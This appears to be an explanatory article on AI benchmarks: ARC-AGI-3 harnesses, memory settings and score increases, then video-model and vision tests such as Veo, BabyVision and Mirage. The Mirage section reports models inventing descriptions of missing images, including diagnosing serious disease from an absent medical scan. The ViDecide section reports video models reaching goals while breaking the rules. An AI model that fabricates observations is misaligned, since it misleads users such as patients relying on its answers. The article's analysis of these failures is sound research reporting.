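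momom2's objection has merit in the middle of the scale. An agent that completes all five levels of a game but takes three times as many actions as the baseline scores 11%. An agent that matches the baseline on the first two levels and then gets stuck scores 20%, although the first agent has clearly learned more of the game.

However, the launch scores would have been low under any reasonable formula, even one without squaring, because the models were failing to complete levels. To save money, ARC Prize stops an agent on any level once it has used five times the baseline number of actions, so an agent that completes a level gets at least (1 ÷ 5)², or 4%, for it. A model with an overall score of 0.5% therefore completed at most an eighth of the levels, with later levels weighted more heavily. Without squaring, Opus 4.6 could have scored at most 2.5%.

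The other disputed choice is to count only actions that affect the game, not computation, so a model can reason for any length of time before each action. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings* describes action efficiency as how well a player turns information from the game into progress, which it says only an interactive test can measure. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* contrasts action efficiency with cost, which most benchmarks measure but which is a poor guide to how much experience a system needed. Counting actions fits Chollet's definition of intelligence, in which experience is one of the things a system should use sparingly.

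This choice leaves out how much computation a player uses. People had at most 30 minutes for a game and no scratch pad, while a model can work through many possible plans before it moves. A high score would show that a system needs little experience of a game, but the system might still need an enormous amount of computation. ARC Prize therefore reports the cost of each run next to the score. Testing a leading model on the full set can cost tens of thousands of dollars, whereas the human testers cost ARC Prize about $13 per attempted game before bonuses. At launch, the models failed even though leaving computation out of the score could only have helped them.

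### The test of hand-built harnesses

The models might also have failed because they had so little help. ARC Prize does not use specially built harnesses for official scores, because it wants to keep out the designer's own ideas about the games. Kamradt told Push to Talk that the test treats whatever customers reach through a commercial model's API, or access interface, as the model. That includes anything the company has built behind the API, if the company sells it for general use and didn't make it for ARC. According to The Decoder, Chollet argues that ordinary people solve these games without special guidance, so a general intelligence should not need any either.

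Before the launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games, then tested the harnesses on the other public games, which the researchers had not seen. One harness, from a group at Duke University, let the model run Python code to search the record of its earlier actions. With this harness, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a version of the game tr87. On bp35, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

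The tr87 result rules out the explanation that the models failed because they couldn't read the grids or send valid actions. Opus 4.6 could evidently do both, since it did them nearly perfectly once it had the harness. ARC Prize also concluded that success with a harness on familiar games does not carry over to unfamiliar ones, but the tr87 and bp35 results support that only weakly. The Decoder describes tr87 as a known environment, but the three games the researchers worked with were ls20, ft09 and vc33. The harness therefore worked on one new game, tr87, and failed on another, bp35. People also found bp35 much harder, with two of fourteen finishing it compared with six of twelve for tr87.

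Later work by the Duke group weakens the conclusion further. Fox and colleagues got Opus 4.6 to 42.4% across all 25 public games with a simple harness that logs every action and lets the model search the log with code. They had access to those games by then, and the public games are the easier ones, but a searchable log isn't specific to any one puzzle.

momom2 compared the ban on harnesses to forbidding models to reason in writing on ARC-AGI-1, and predicted that the test would fall once models learned to build such aids for themselves. ARC Prize expects something similar. It points out that written reasoning began as an outside technique and later became part of OpenAI's o1 model, and it expects the best general ideas from harnesses to go the same way. The disagreement is mostly about whether a model should get credit before that happens.

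### How GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 failed

The next generation of models did no better at first. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays to explain the low scores. Staff wrote down the correct strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare it with the models' recorded reasoning, and checked the findings by hand. GPT-5.5's reasoning was not visible in the normal test, so its explanations come from separate runs with a different setup, where it may have played somewhat differently.

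The most common failure was identifying what an action did without working out what it was for. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern shown in the corner. Opus 4.7 had identified the action that turned the container by its fourth step, and had observed another action apply the paint by its sixth. It never combined them into a plan for copying the pattern, and it scored 0%.

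Models also did badly because they mistook the games for superficially similar ones from their training. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, which is about combining the features of a key, as the arcade game Breakout, and it used its actions to test ideas that only made sense in Breakout. It too scored 0%. Kamradt had told Push to Talk that a model will mistake a game for Battleships or Pac-Man and be unable to correct the mistake.

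In the third kind of failure, a model completed a level without learning how the game worked. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The level was easy enough to complete despite this mistake. The second level required the player to match shapes and push them into place, but Opus kept its mistaken belief, began clicking on each target to fill it, and never recovered. It scored 2.04%. Since ka59 has seven levels, even a perfect first level would have earned only 1/28 of the total, or 3.6%, which seems appropriate for a level that a player can pass by accident.

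ARC Prize also found that Opus 4.7 tended to settle quickly on a theory and act on it even when it was false, while GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities but had trouble committing to one. In ka59, GPT-5.5 correctly identified the two targets and the second character it could switch to, but did not use this information to make a plan.

GPT-6 Astra has scored 62.7% or 99.9% on the test, depending on how much of its earlier work the harness preserves. These scores make an earlier prediction by Donkers look doubtful. He saw the failures described above as a basic defect in how developers train such models, and told Push to Talk that, in his personal opinion, only a system built on "a completely new paradigm" would master the test, perhaps one that did not use today's standard training method.

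## The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores and the dispute over its cause

Between March and September 2026, the best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in ARC Prize's ordinary test. The score reached 99.9% in a second version of the test, which lets a model keep more of its earlier work. There are three main explanations for the rise. The newer models may reason better, the ordinary test may have left out a kind of memory that the models normally use, and developers may have trained their models on similar games once the format was public. All three could be true, so the dispute is mostly about how much each contributed.

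| Date (2026) | Model | Harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | Semi-private | 0.5% |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | Standard | Semi-private | 1.5% |
| By July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Semi-private | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | Semi-private | 30.2% |
| 29 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own | Public | 38.3% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | Semi-private | 62.7% |
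| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | Semi-private | 99.9% |

The Standard harness is the ordinary version of the test, and the Provider Adapter version preserves more. The scores come from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* for Opus 4.8 and *Claude Opus 5* (2026) for Opus 5. ARC Prize had time to test Opus 5 at only one level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it replies.

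These scores are less exact than they look. ARC Prize's policy is to report a single run rather than an average. In June it also changed the prompt, after noticing that GPT and Gemini models responded to the original differently from other models. Scores on the public games are not comparable with scores on the semi-private ones, and ARC Prize has been inconsistent about which set is harder. In its testing policy, ARC Prize describes the public games as harder, but in June it said it had designed them to be easier, and both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol did better on them.

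ARC Prize does not appear to have published scores for GPT-6.2 Astra, which the newsletter thezvi calls the latest frontier model, or for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. A score in the Standard harness would be more useful than one in a setup where scores have already reached 99.9%.

### What a model keeps between moves

The ARC-AGI-3 software documented in ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)* takes one action from each of the model's replies, so a game that needs 300 actions needs at least 300 replies. Before each reply, the model usually writes reasoning that the user doesn't see. The two harnesses differ in what they do with that reasoning afterwards and in how they handle a conversation that gets too long.

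The Standard harness discards a model's private reasoning after every action. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and the brief notes it had written with them, but not the plans and inferences behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn.

The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Each grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the conversation could hold only about 42 grids. By the later levels of a long game, the conversation no longer included the moves from which the model had learned the rules. The model would still have those rules only if it had kept repeating them in its notes.

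The Provider Adapter uses the memory features that a model's developer has designed for it. For Astra there are two:

- **Retained reasoning.** OpenAI's system saves the private reasoning and returns it to the model on the next turn. ARC Prize cannot read it.
- **Compaction.** When the conversation gets too long, the system replaces the older part with a summary instead of deleting it.

Neither harness changes the model's weights, and neither seems to carry anything from one game to the next. ARC Prize says the notes in the Standard harness last throughout an environment, its word for a game, and its software guide mentions no memory that lasts longer. Within a game, a model can use the reset action, which ARC Prize's *Actions* describes as restarting the game or level. Notes from a failed attempt should survive a reset because it is an ordinary move, although ARC Prize doesn't say so explicitly.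 Astra's scores are therefore evidence of in-context learning, which starts from scratch in each game, and not of continual learning.

*ARC AGI Arcade*, the software vendor Agno's account of its own runs on the public games, shows how much carrying notes over can raise scores. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 37.33 without help and 96.42 with notes that GPT-5.6 had written. If GPT-5.6 wrote the notes while playing the same games, they were closer to a walkthrough than to general advice.

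### OpenAI's experiment with two settings

OpenAI investigated Sol's 7.8% score because it seemed too low for a model that had solved long-standing problems in mathematics and finished the game *Pokémon FireRed* from screen images alone. In the ARC-AGI-3 replays, Sol spent a long time on each action and made little progress.

OpenAI then had Sol play the public games again with retained reasoning and compaction turned on. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. In one game where no leading model had got past the first level, Sol completed all six levels.

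The fall in the amount of text supports the memory explanation for the gain. If Sol had done better by thinking harder, it should have written more, but it wrote less because it no longer had to interpret the game from the beginning on every turn. However, OpenAI gives no separate score for either setting, so it is unclear which mattered more.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with Sol's official 7.8% and Opus 5's 30.2%. Those last two scores are from the semi-private games and the 38.3% is not, so the experiment doesn't show that Sol beats Opus 5. The settings roughly tripled Sol's score, although comparing 38.3% with 7.8% suggests a fivefold increase. The official comparison between the two models may also have been unfair. The Decoder reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older OpenAI interface that lacked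 features Anthropic's already offered.

ARC Prize had barred specially built harnesses from official tests, so it had to decide whether these settings were acceptable. According to The Decoder, Chollet said in response to OpenAI's results that a harness is off limits if someone made it for the benchmark or built knowledge of the benchmark's format into it. He considered general settings fair if the company did not develop them for ARC-AGI-3 and offers them to every customer. He acknowledged that models might then run under unequal conditions, but said this was acceptable if ARC Prize clearly reported the settings and the cost.

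This distinction seems right. A harness can score very highly when people put their own understanding of the games into it. In April, ARC Prize itself listed a "Human Intelligence Harness" on its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* with 95.3% on the public games, when the best model scored 0.5% in the official test. A saved train of thought contains nothing about the games except what the model worked out while playing. Human testers could also remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, so retained reasoning makes the model's test conditions more like theirs.

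ARC Prize still reports the Standard score because the Standard harness gives every model the same interface, and because ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games using only the notes it chooses to keep. The shared interface makes the Standard harness better for comparing different companies' models. The Provider Adapter is fairer for comparing models with people, because the human testers also kept their reasoning from one move to the next.

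Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the objection that Astra's adapter is proprietary and unavailable to rival developers. Rivals cannot use OpenAI's saved reasoning, but they can build the same kind of feature for their own models, which ARC Prize's policy allows. The article also reports that independent researchers attribute the record scores to heavy prompt optimization, though neither of the two settings is a prompt.

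### Astra in the two harnesses

ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in each harness.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort makes a large difference to scores in the Standard harness but almost none in the adapter. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. It also corrects a widespread comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, which Constantin's own publication had helped spread. The two scores came from different harnesses.

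Her headline goes too far, because Sol had the same two settings in July and reached only 38.3%. At maximum effort, switching from Sol to Astra raised the score by about 55 points in the Standard harness and about 60 with the memory settings on. The memory settings raised Sol's score by 25 points and Astra's by 36. The comparison is rough, since OpenAI ran Sol's test with the memory settings itself and used the public games. But it suggests that the model and the memory settings both mattered, and that the model mattered more.

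In the bottom row of the table, where effort was set to "none", Astra should have had no private reasoning for the adapter to retain, yet the adapter raised its score from 35.2% to 96.7%. In the Standard harness, Astra also scored twice as high with no effort as with low effort. ARC Prize doesn't explain either result. At the "none" setting, Astra may have worked things out in its visible replies. The Standard harness would keep that work, at least until the conversation grew too long, but discard the private reasoning that Astra did at low effort. Compaction would then account for most of the adapter's remaining advantage. It is also possible that "none" does not turn off private reasoning completely.

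Better memory made Astra both more successful and cheaper to run. On games it solved in both harnesses at the same effort level, it used 49% fewer tokens and finished about 3.7 times faster with the adapter. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, compared with $26,098 for the best Standard run. The cheaper run still cost about $340 for each of the 55 games, far more than the roughly $13 ARC Prize paid a person per attempted game. All twelve of Astra's runs exceeded the limit of $10,000 per run in ARC Prize's testing policy.

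### How Astra played

Astra's notes give some evidence about how it learned the games. It kept track of objects, positions, rules and unfinished plans, and made up a shorthand for them as it played. In the game s5i5, where the player adjusts coloured mechanisms, one of its plans included the steps "retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", in which 8 and 10 stand for colours. Another note listed the coordinates of the control for each operation. In wa30, it recorded the turn number, its position, the direction it was facing and that it was carrying nothing.

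ARC Prize found Astra's notes unusually precise and dense, though it had seen similar notes from other models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 had already translated games into algebraic notation and worked out equations for reflections. Opus 5 completed five public games that no model had beaten, four of them at or above human level.

Astra turned its observations into rules and used them to work out long sequences of moves. This is a clear change from Opus 4.7, which learned what individual actions did in cd82 but never combined them into a plan.

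With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline excludes everyone who gave up or got stuck. OpenAI estimates from the published records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. If the semi-private games are about as hard for people, Astra did better than the average tester even in the Standard harness.

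ARC Prize had expected that even if a model eventually solved a game, it would need many more actions than a human to explore it. This is still true of brute-force methods. Leading models, however, tend either to fail to understand a level or to understand it and then play about as efficiently as a person. Few of them seem to finish levels slowly, so momom2's complaint about the squared score matters less for these models.

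ARC Prize also let Astra write and run its own code in PRO-LONG, the harness from the Duke group. In the maze game tu93, Astra first wrote a program for finding routes, then added one for combat, one for moving guards, and one to check its predictions against the game's actual results. ARC Prize treats this as the joint performance of a model and its tools, because the human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

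The notes and programs make it hard to attribute the whole rise to memory, as do the scores in the Standard harness, where Anthropic's models went from 1.5% to 30.2% in under two months without the adapter. ARC Prize credits Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning. Better note-taking may also have contributed, because a dense shorthand preserves more of what a model has learned when everything else is lost. Memory also seems to help only a model that can use it. In May, ARC Prize adapted the agent harness OpenClaw to allow memory and code, and it scored 5.2% on the public games.

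### Whether the models had practised on similar games

A model could also become better at ARC-AGI-3 by training on many games of the same kind. Anthropic hasn't explained Opus 5's improvement, but The Decoder points out that the company developed the model after ARC-AGI-3 and its format became public. ARC Prize had also shown some games in its 2025 preview. A company could ask people to label useful actions, failed attempts and recoveries in similar puzzles, then use reinforcement learning to reward the model for exploring and discovering rules. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this or trained on the actual test games.

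The best available evidence comes from Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. As in ARC-AGI-3, the player faces hidden rules. Some of the games use common puzzle mechanics, and at least one combines rules in a less familiar way. Because Witness is private and less prominent than ARC-AGI-3, companies have less opportunity and reason to train for it. If Opus 5 had become much better at learning unknown games in general, it should have improved greatly on Witness too.

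Opus 5 gained much less on Witness. It scored 43.4, a statistical tie with Anthropic's Fable 5 and the open-weight model Kimi K3, whereas it had beaten Anthropic's Fable models by about ten points on ARC-AGI-3. Results on two individual games were more suggestive of the cause. In a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. It could not have learned them from that game, so it must have recognised the type of puzzle or guessed. In the other game, which had a less familiar combination of rules, it scored below Opus 4.8. Ning said this pattern fits training on data from the genre, but that Witness results cannot show what data Anthropic used.

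Kamradt disputed how much follows from this, arguing that the conventional puzzle may not have tested novelty and that a poor result on one unusual game could be an isolated lapse. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, despite doing far worse overall. Kamradt said that judging how broad the improvement was would require detailed results from a larger number of unfamiliar tasks. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had made broader gains on Witness, though these were much smaller than its gains on ARC-AGI-3.

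The size of the two gains may also depend on how each test is scored. On an ARC-AGI-3 level, a model that takes three times as many actions as a human scores 11%, while one that takes the same number scores 100%. If Witness scores rise more evenly as models improve, the same improvement would look smaller there. Without the full design and results of Witness, the comparison gives reason to suspect narrow training but can't confirm it. The comparison also predates Astra, so it can't show whether Astra's further improvement was equally narrow.

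OpenAI points to some evidence that its models could learn games outside the ARC format. Sol completed a randomized daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out after the model's knowledge cutoff. One success in the sequel to a well-known game doesn't show how Sol would do with mechanics it had never read about.

A leak of the semi-private games would be more damaging than practice on similar games. ARC Prize forbids the companies whose models it tests from keeping the data, and it monitors the gap between public and semi-private scores for signs of a leak. It mentions no such signs in its account of Astra's results.

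Even if Astra was trained on similar games, its high scores would still be evidence that it can learn new ones, because the semi-private games have their own mechanics and Astra had to discover each game's rules and goal by playing. But AdA also learned new tasks in context about as quickly as people, within the one family of worlds that its developers had prepared it for. Astra may have a similar skill for a much more varied family of games, or it may have a more general ability to learn. High scores on ARC-AGI-3 alone can't show which. Once developers know the format, high scores also can't show that a model can cope with something its developers did not foresee.

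### ARC Prize's verdict and the next test

ARC Prize considers Astra's results a major milestone and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but does not claim that Astra is AGI. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a near-perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI. The games have a narrow format, fixed goals and deterministic rules (the same action in the same situation always has the same result). ARC Prize defines AGI in terms of any skill a human can acquire, and most human skills lack these features.

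*ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026), TBPN Digest's summary of an interview with ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop, mentions plans to release a new version of the test every year up to a fifth. ARC Prize's policy cites wear on its semi-private games as a reason to replace its tests often. In late November 2026, the policy still listed only the first three tests, and ARC Prize does not appear to have released ARC-AGI-4. It is considering how future tests could measure open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help create more capable successors.

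## Video and image models on visual problems they were not trained for

A person sees an ARC-AGI-3 game on a screen, but a language model receives the same grid as rows of characters, so a high score does not require it to interpret a picture. Two tests with real pictures seem to contradict each other. Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, found that Google's video generator Veo 3 could perform dozens of visual tasks that its developers had not trained it for. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *BabyVision*, found that leading multimodal models did worse than six-year-olds at basic visual tasks such as following a tangled line.

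### How a picture becomes tokens

Multimodal language models generally split a picture into small squares, much as Gato did, and a network turns each square into an image token, a list of numbers that describes what is in it. The language model processes the image tokens and the tokens of the user's question as one sequence, then writes its reasoning and answer in words.

A model can lose visual detail when it turns an image into tokens, which may not preserve a tiny difference between two shapes. It can also lose detail when it reasons in writing, which can hold only what words can express. Chen and colleagues call this second problem the verbalization bottleneck. For example, "a red car on a road" describes a scene well enough for most purposes, but no ordinary sentence captures the exact curve of a boundary.

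One puzzle has three tangled lines that connect pieces of rubbish to coloured bins. Gemini 3 Pro described the plastic cup's line as running left, along the bottom and up to the green bin. The correct bin was blue, and Gemini got it wrong because it switched to another line at a crossing. The route it described sounded plausible, so rereading the description would not have exposed the mistake.

Chen and colleagues inferred the bottleneck from wrong answers like this one, not from measurements inside the models. The image tokens normally stay in the context while a model writes, so it isn't limited to its own description. But other evidence also indicates that models have trouble with images that reasoning alone does not explain. Wiedemer and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on mazes presented both as typed characters and as images. It beat Veo 3 on small typed mazes, so it could evidently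 plan a route through them once it knew where the walls were, but it generally struggled with the images.

### Getting an answer out of a video generator

Veo takes a picture and a written instruction and generates an eight-second video that begins with that picture. Wiedemer and colleagues therefore described each problem as a change that could happen in a video. To find the edges in a photograph, they asked for the edges to turn into black outlines while everything else faded away. To solve a maze, they asked for a red circle to slide along the white path to a green one. The answer is then in the last frame or in the movement across frames. They call solving problems this way "chain-of-frames", by analogy with the step-by-step written reasoning of language models.

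Researchers tested the video model Veo on 62 tasks, generating twelve videos for each and judging the results themselves. The tasks included sharpening blurred photographs, showing which objects float, recolouring pictures and solving puzzles. Success varied widely. Veo drove a robot to a blue area in seven of twelve videos, but it popped numbered bubbles in the right order in only one of twelve, and solved a grid puzzle in the style of ARC-AGI in one of twelve.

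Wiedemer and colleagues treat any success rate above zero as a sign that Veo has the ability, and a rate near 100% as a sign that it is reliable. This is a generous standard. In one task, a person had to get a walnut out of an aquarium. The person used a tool in eleven of the twelve videos, but only one video showed the walnut being retrieved without anything passing through the glass.

Some of the solutions may have come from a language model instead of the video model, because Google's service first uses a language model to rewrite the user's instruction. Veo completed a small Sudoku in two thirds of its attempts, and Wiedemer and colleagues think the language model probably solved it. They found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably solve the mazes, the symmetry puzzles or the robot task from the image alone, so the video model probably solved those itself.

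For seven tasks, they measured performance more carefully. The numerical results below are the best of ten attempts.

| Task | Veo 3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Finding edges (score from 0 to 1) | 0.77 | 0.90 for a specialised model |
| Colouring in each object (overlap from 0 to 1) | 0.74 | 0.73 for Nano Banana, Google's image editor |
| Lining up all the animals in a photograph | Up to 93% | Veo 2 was about as good as chance |
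| Editing a picture as instructed | Kept fine detail, but tended to add movement | – |
| Solving 5 × 5 mazes | 78% | 14% for Veo 2 |
| Completing a symmetrical pattern | Far ahead of both rivals | Veo 2 and Nano Banana |
| Completing a visual analogy | Managed colour and size, but not reflection or rotation | Veo 2 struggled with all four |

Google released Veo 3 about three months after Veo 2, so the improvement was fast. Specialised models were still better at the classic tasks of finding edges and outlining objects. Wiedemer and colleagues expect general video models to eventually replace most of these specialised models, as general language models replaced separate programs for translation and summarising.

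### What success in ten attempts means

For the maze test, Wiedemer and colleagues generated 50 random mazes of each size and had Veo make ten videos for each maze. Software tracked the red circle frame by frame. A video failed if the circle crossed a wall or the goal moved, even if the circle ended up in the right place. A maze counted as solved if at least one of its ten videos passed.

A model can do well by this measure while failing most of the time. A model with a 14% chance of solving any given maze on each attempt would fail ten times in a row about 22% of the time (0.86¹⁰), so it should solve about 78% of the mazes within ten attempts, which is Veo 3's score. Because mazes differ in difficulty, that score is consistent with a single-attempt success rate anywhere from about 8% to 78%.

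Allowing ten attempts also raises the score of a model that is guessing. In the animal task, each photograph had between one and nine animals, and a video was correct if it ended with the right number. Random guessing would be right in about one attempt in nine, but it would be right at least once in ten attempts for about 69% of the photographs. Veo 3's 93% is better than that, but less impressive than it looks.

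Repeated attempts are a fair way to find out whether a model can ever solve a problem, but they are less useful to someone who needs an answer. Software can check a maze solution automatically, but for many problems a user would have to work out which of ten videos was right. Taking the most common answer can even make results worse if the model has a consistent bias. Veo 3 scored below chance on analogies that involved reflection or rotation, and its results were worse still when the most common answer from ten attempts was used. It usually reflected or rotated the object, but along the wrong axis.

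Nano Banana, which draws the whole route at once, matched or beat Veo 3, which animates it, on rectangular mazes. But Nano Banana failed every irregular maze, which Wiedemer and colleagues had drawn by hand, while Veo 3 could solve some. This difference on irregular mazes is their best evidence that producing an answer frame by frame helps.

### How new the tasks were to Veo

Wiedemer and colleagues call these results zero-shot because Veo received no examples and its developers had not explicitly trained it for any of the tasks except removing visual noise. The tasks may still have been familiar, since Veo learned from a vast amount of video and the web has plenty of animated mazes and photo-editing demonstrations. One result suggests that familiarity helps. Veo outlined objects better when the instructions asked for a green background than for a white one (0.74 against 0.66), possibly because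 green screens are common in film.

People also contributed by finding wording that worked. Wiedemer and colleagues tested ten versions of the instruction for completing a symmetrical pattern. The best version's success rate was 40 percentage points higher than the worst's on recognisable shapes and 64 points higher on random patterns. They conclude that their scores are a lower bound on what Veo can do, because better instructions might exist. That is a fair claim about Veo's potential, but a person would not need ten versions of the instruction to do the same task.

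Veo's weights stayed fixed and it generated each video independently, so it could not learn from a failed attempt. Unlike Astra in ARC-AGI-3, it did not work out an unknown rule by acting and observing the results. The study shows that instructions can elicit a surprisingly wide range of abilities from one model, which is some evidence of flexibility, but those abilities came from training.

### Whether the videos follow the rules

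A video model can reach the correct final image through steps that break the rules of the task. Later benchmarks check for this and have found that newer models do it often. *RISE-Video* (2026) tests rules that the instructions don't state, such as how a chameleon changes colour to match a branch. Veo 3.1 came second with 22.3% accuracy, and OpenAI's Sora 2 came third with 21.3%.

He, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *VGI-Bench*, tested video models on 27 kinds of task, including driving a toy car through a maze, packing a beach bag and untying a knot. They used realistic pictures because models more often broke down or ignored the rules when they got line drawings, which are less like the videos they had trained on. Each video receives two marks, which He and colleagues multiply:

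- **Completeness** is 1 if the video reaches the goal, 0.5 if it gets part of the way and 0 if it fails.
- **Rule-following** is an average over a checklist. An item with x violations earns 1 ÷ (x + 1), so one violation halves the credit for that item.

If the checklist has five items and the toy car reaches the goal but drives through a wall once, the video scores 1 × (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) ÷ 5, or 90%. The best model, ByteDance's Seedance 2.0, averaged 51.0%. MiniMax-H3 scored 44.4%, Kling 3.0 44.0%, Sora 2 36.7% and Veo 3.1 32.0%. A model that got halfway through every task without breaking a rule would score 50%, so these scores are not success rates.

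He and colleagues kept a task only if at least one leading model solved an easy example and at least one failed it. The benchmark therefore covers tasks that current models could partly do, so its scores don't measure what share of visual problems in general the models can handle. The marking, done by Gemini 3 Flash, is also imperfect. When people preferred one of two videos, its marking matched their preference 73% of the time.

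In one failed video, a laptop lid tilted up but the cup on it did not roll off. In another, a second car appeared partway through a maze. He and colleagues also described the full solution in the instructions, so that the model only had to show it. This helped some models, but the gains were limited, so many of the failures were in carrying out a plan rather than finding one.

Video models also seem to have trouble correcting their mistakes. They typically start with random visual noise and remove it in steps until a clear video appears. A study by He and colleagues examined the unfinished videos of four open-source models over 40 steps. Between any two checkpoints, fewer than 1% of the videos changed from a wrong solution to a correct one. In the middle of the process, nearly a quarter changed from one wrong solution to another. Most of the later steps only sharpened a solution that had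 already formed.

*ViDecide* (2026), a paper on teaching video models to plan, gives the clearest measurement of cheating. It uses Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. When a model generated all the frames together, 98.2% of its videos reached the goal but only 50.8% obeyed every rule. When it generated the frames in order, the share that obeyed every rule was only 0.5 percentage points lower than the share that reached the goal. A likely explanation is that a model generating all the frames together can fix the ending first and then fill in whatever movement connects it to the start.

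This problem undermines tests that look only at the final frame. Wiedemer and colleagues avoided it in their maze test by checking the whole path, but not in the walnut task, where they counted videos as successes even if something passed through the glass.

### BabyVision and the skills of young children

BabyVision tests the other kind of multimodal model, which takes in a picture and answers in words. Chen and colleagues started from children's textbooks and tests of visual development and collected 388 questions of 22 types. They kept the wording short and avoided pictures that required reading or cultural knowledge. The questions fall into four groups:

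| Group | Examples | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine discrimination | Find the odd one out, match a shadow | 92.3% | 46.2% | 27.3% |
| Visual tracking | Follow a line, solve a maze | 94.6% | 43.4% | 34.9% |
| Spatial perception | Count stacked blocks, fold paper | 94.7% | 53.7% | 35.2% |
| Pattern recognition | Continue a rotation, overlay two shapes | 97.8% | 53.9% | 54.9% |
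| All questions | | 94.1% | 49.7% | 34.4% |

The other models did worse, with Claude Opus 4.5 scoring 14.2% and the best open-source model 22.2%. No model scored above 21.2% on counting stacked blocks, some of them hidden, while the adults scored 100%. The models did better on rotations and logical patterns, perhaps because they could state the rule in words and apply it.

The comparison with children is weaker than the one with adults. Sixteen adults, all with university degrees, answered the full set. The 80 children, 20 in each of four age groups, came from one school and answered only 20 questions. Most models scored well below the average three-year-old on these questions. Gemini scored above the three-year-olds but about 20 points below the six-year-olds. Chen and colleagues write that even three-year-olds solve such tasks "effortlessly", but that can't be quite right if Gemini outscored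 them while getting many questions wrong.

Scores have risen since January 2026. In June, the highest score listed by LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark results, was 68.5% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. That is nearly 19 points above Gemini's original score and about 26 below the adults'. The site listed only four models, all with scores reported by their developers. Moonshot also employed several of BabyVision's creators. It is unclear from the listing whether Kimi could use code to enlarge or measure parts of a picture, which would make the task different from the one people did. Newer models such as Astra may well do better.

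Chen and colleagues also tested whether drawing the answer would avoid the verbalization bottleneck, but drawing did not make up for poor perception. They adapted 280 questions so that an image generator could circle an object or trace a path. The best generator, Nano Banana Pro, scored 18.3%, although people who checked one set of its drawings by hand accepted 26.8%. All three generators scored 0% on following lines and on mazes, though a maze drawing counted only if it followed the same route as the reference solution.

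### Image benchmarks without the images

Given this weakness at basic perception, models do surprisingly well on other image benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro scored 81.0% on MMMU-Pro, a test of university-level questions with diagrams, charts and photographs. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such scores depend on the pictures by asking models the same questions with the pictures removed.

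The models rarely pointed out that an image was missing. On a separate set of 200 questions about missing images, all the models Asadi and colleagues tested gave made-up descriptions, which the researchers call mirages, on average more than 60% of the time. When asked for a diagnosis from a missing medical image, Gemini 3 Pro often reported a serious disease.

The models also got many of the benchmark questions right without the pictures.

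| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | With images, cleaned set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (university subjects) | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 67.1% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 41.1% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 52.3% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 23.2% |

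A model can get a question right without its picture if the wording gives the answer away, the other options are implausible, or it has seen the question in training. Asadi and colleagues demonstrated the first two by training a small text-only model on chest X-ray questions with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions from the same benchmark, it beat every leading multimodal model and outscored radiologists by more than ten percentage points on average, because it had learned how the questions were written. GPT-4o had already answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU, an earlier version of the university test, correctly without images, according to *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025).

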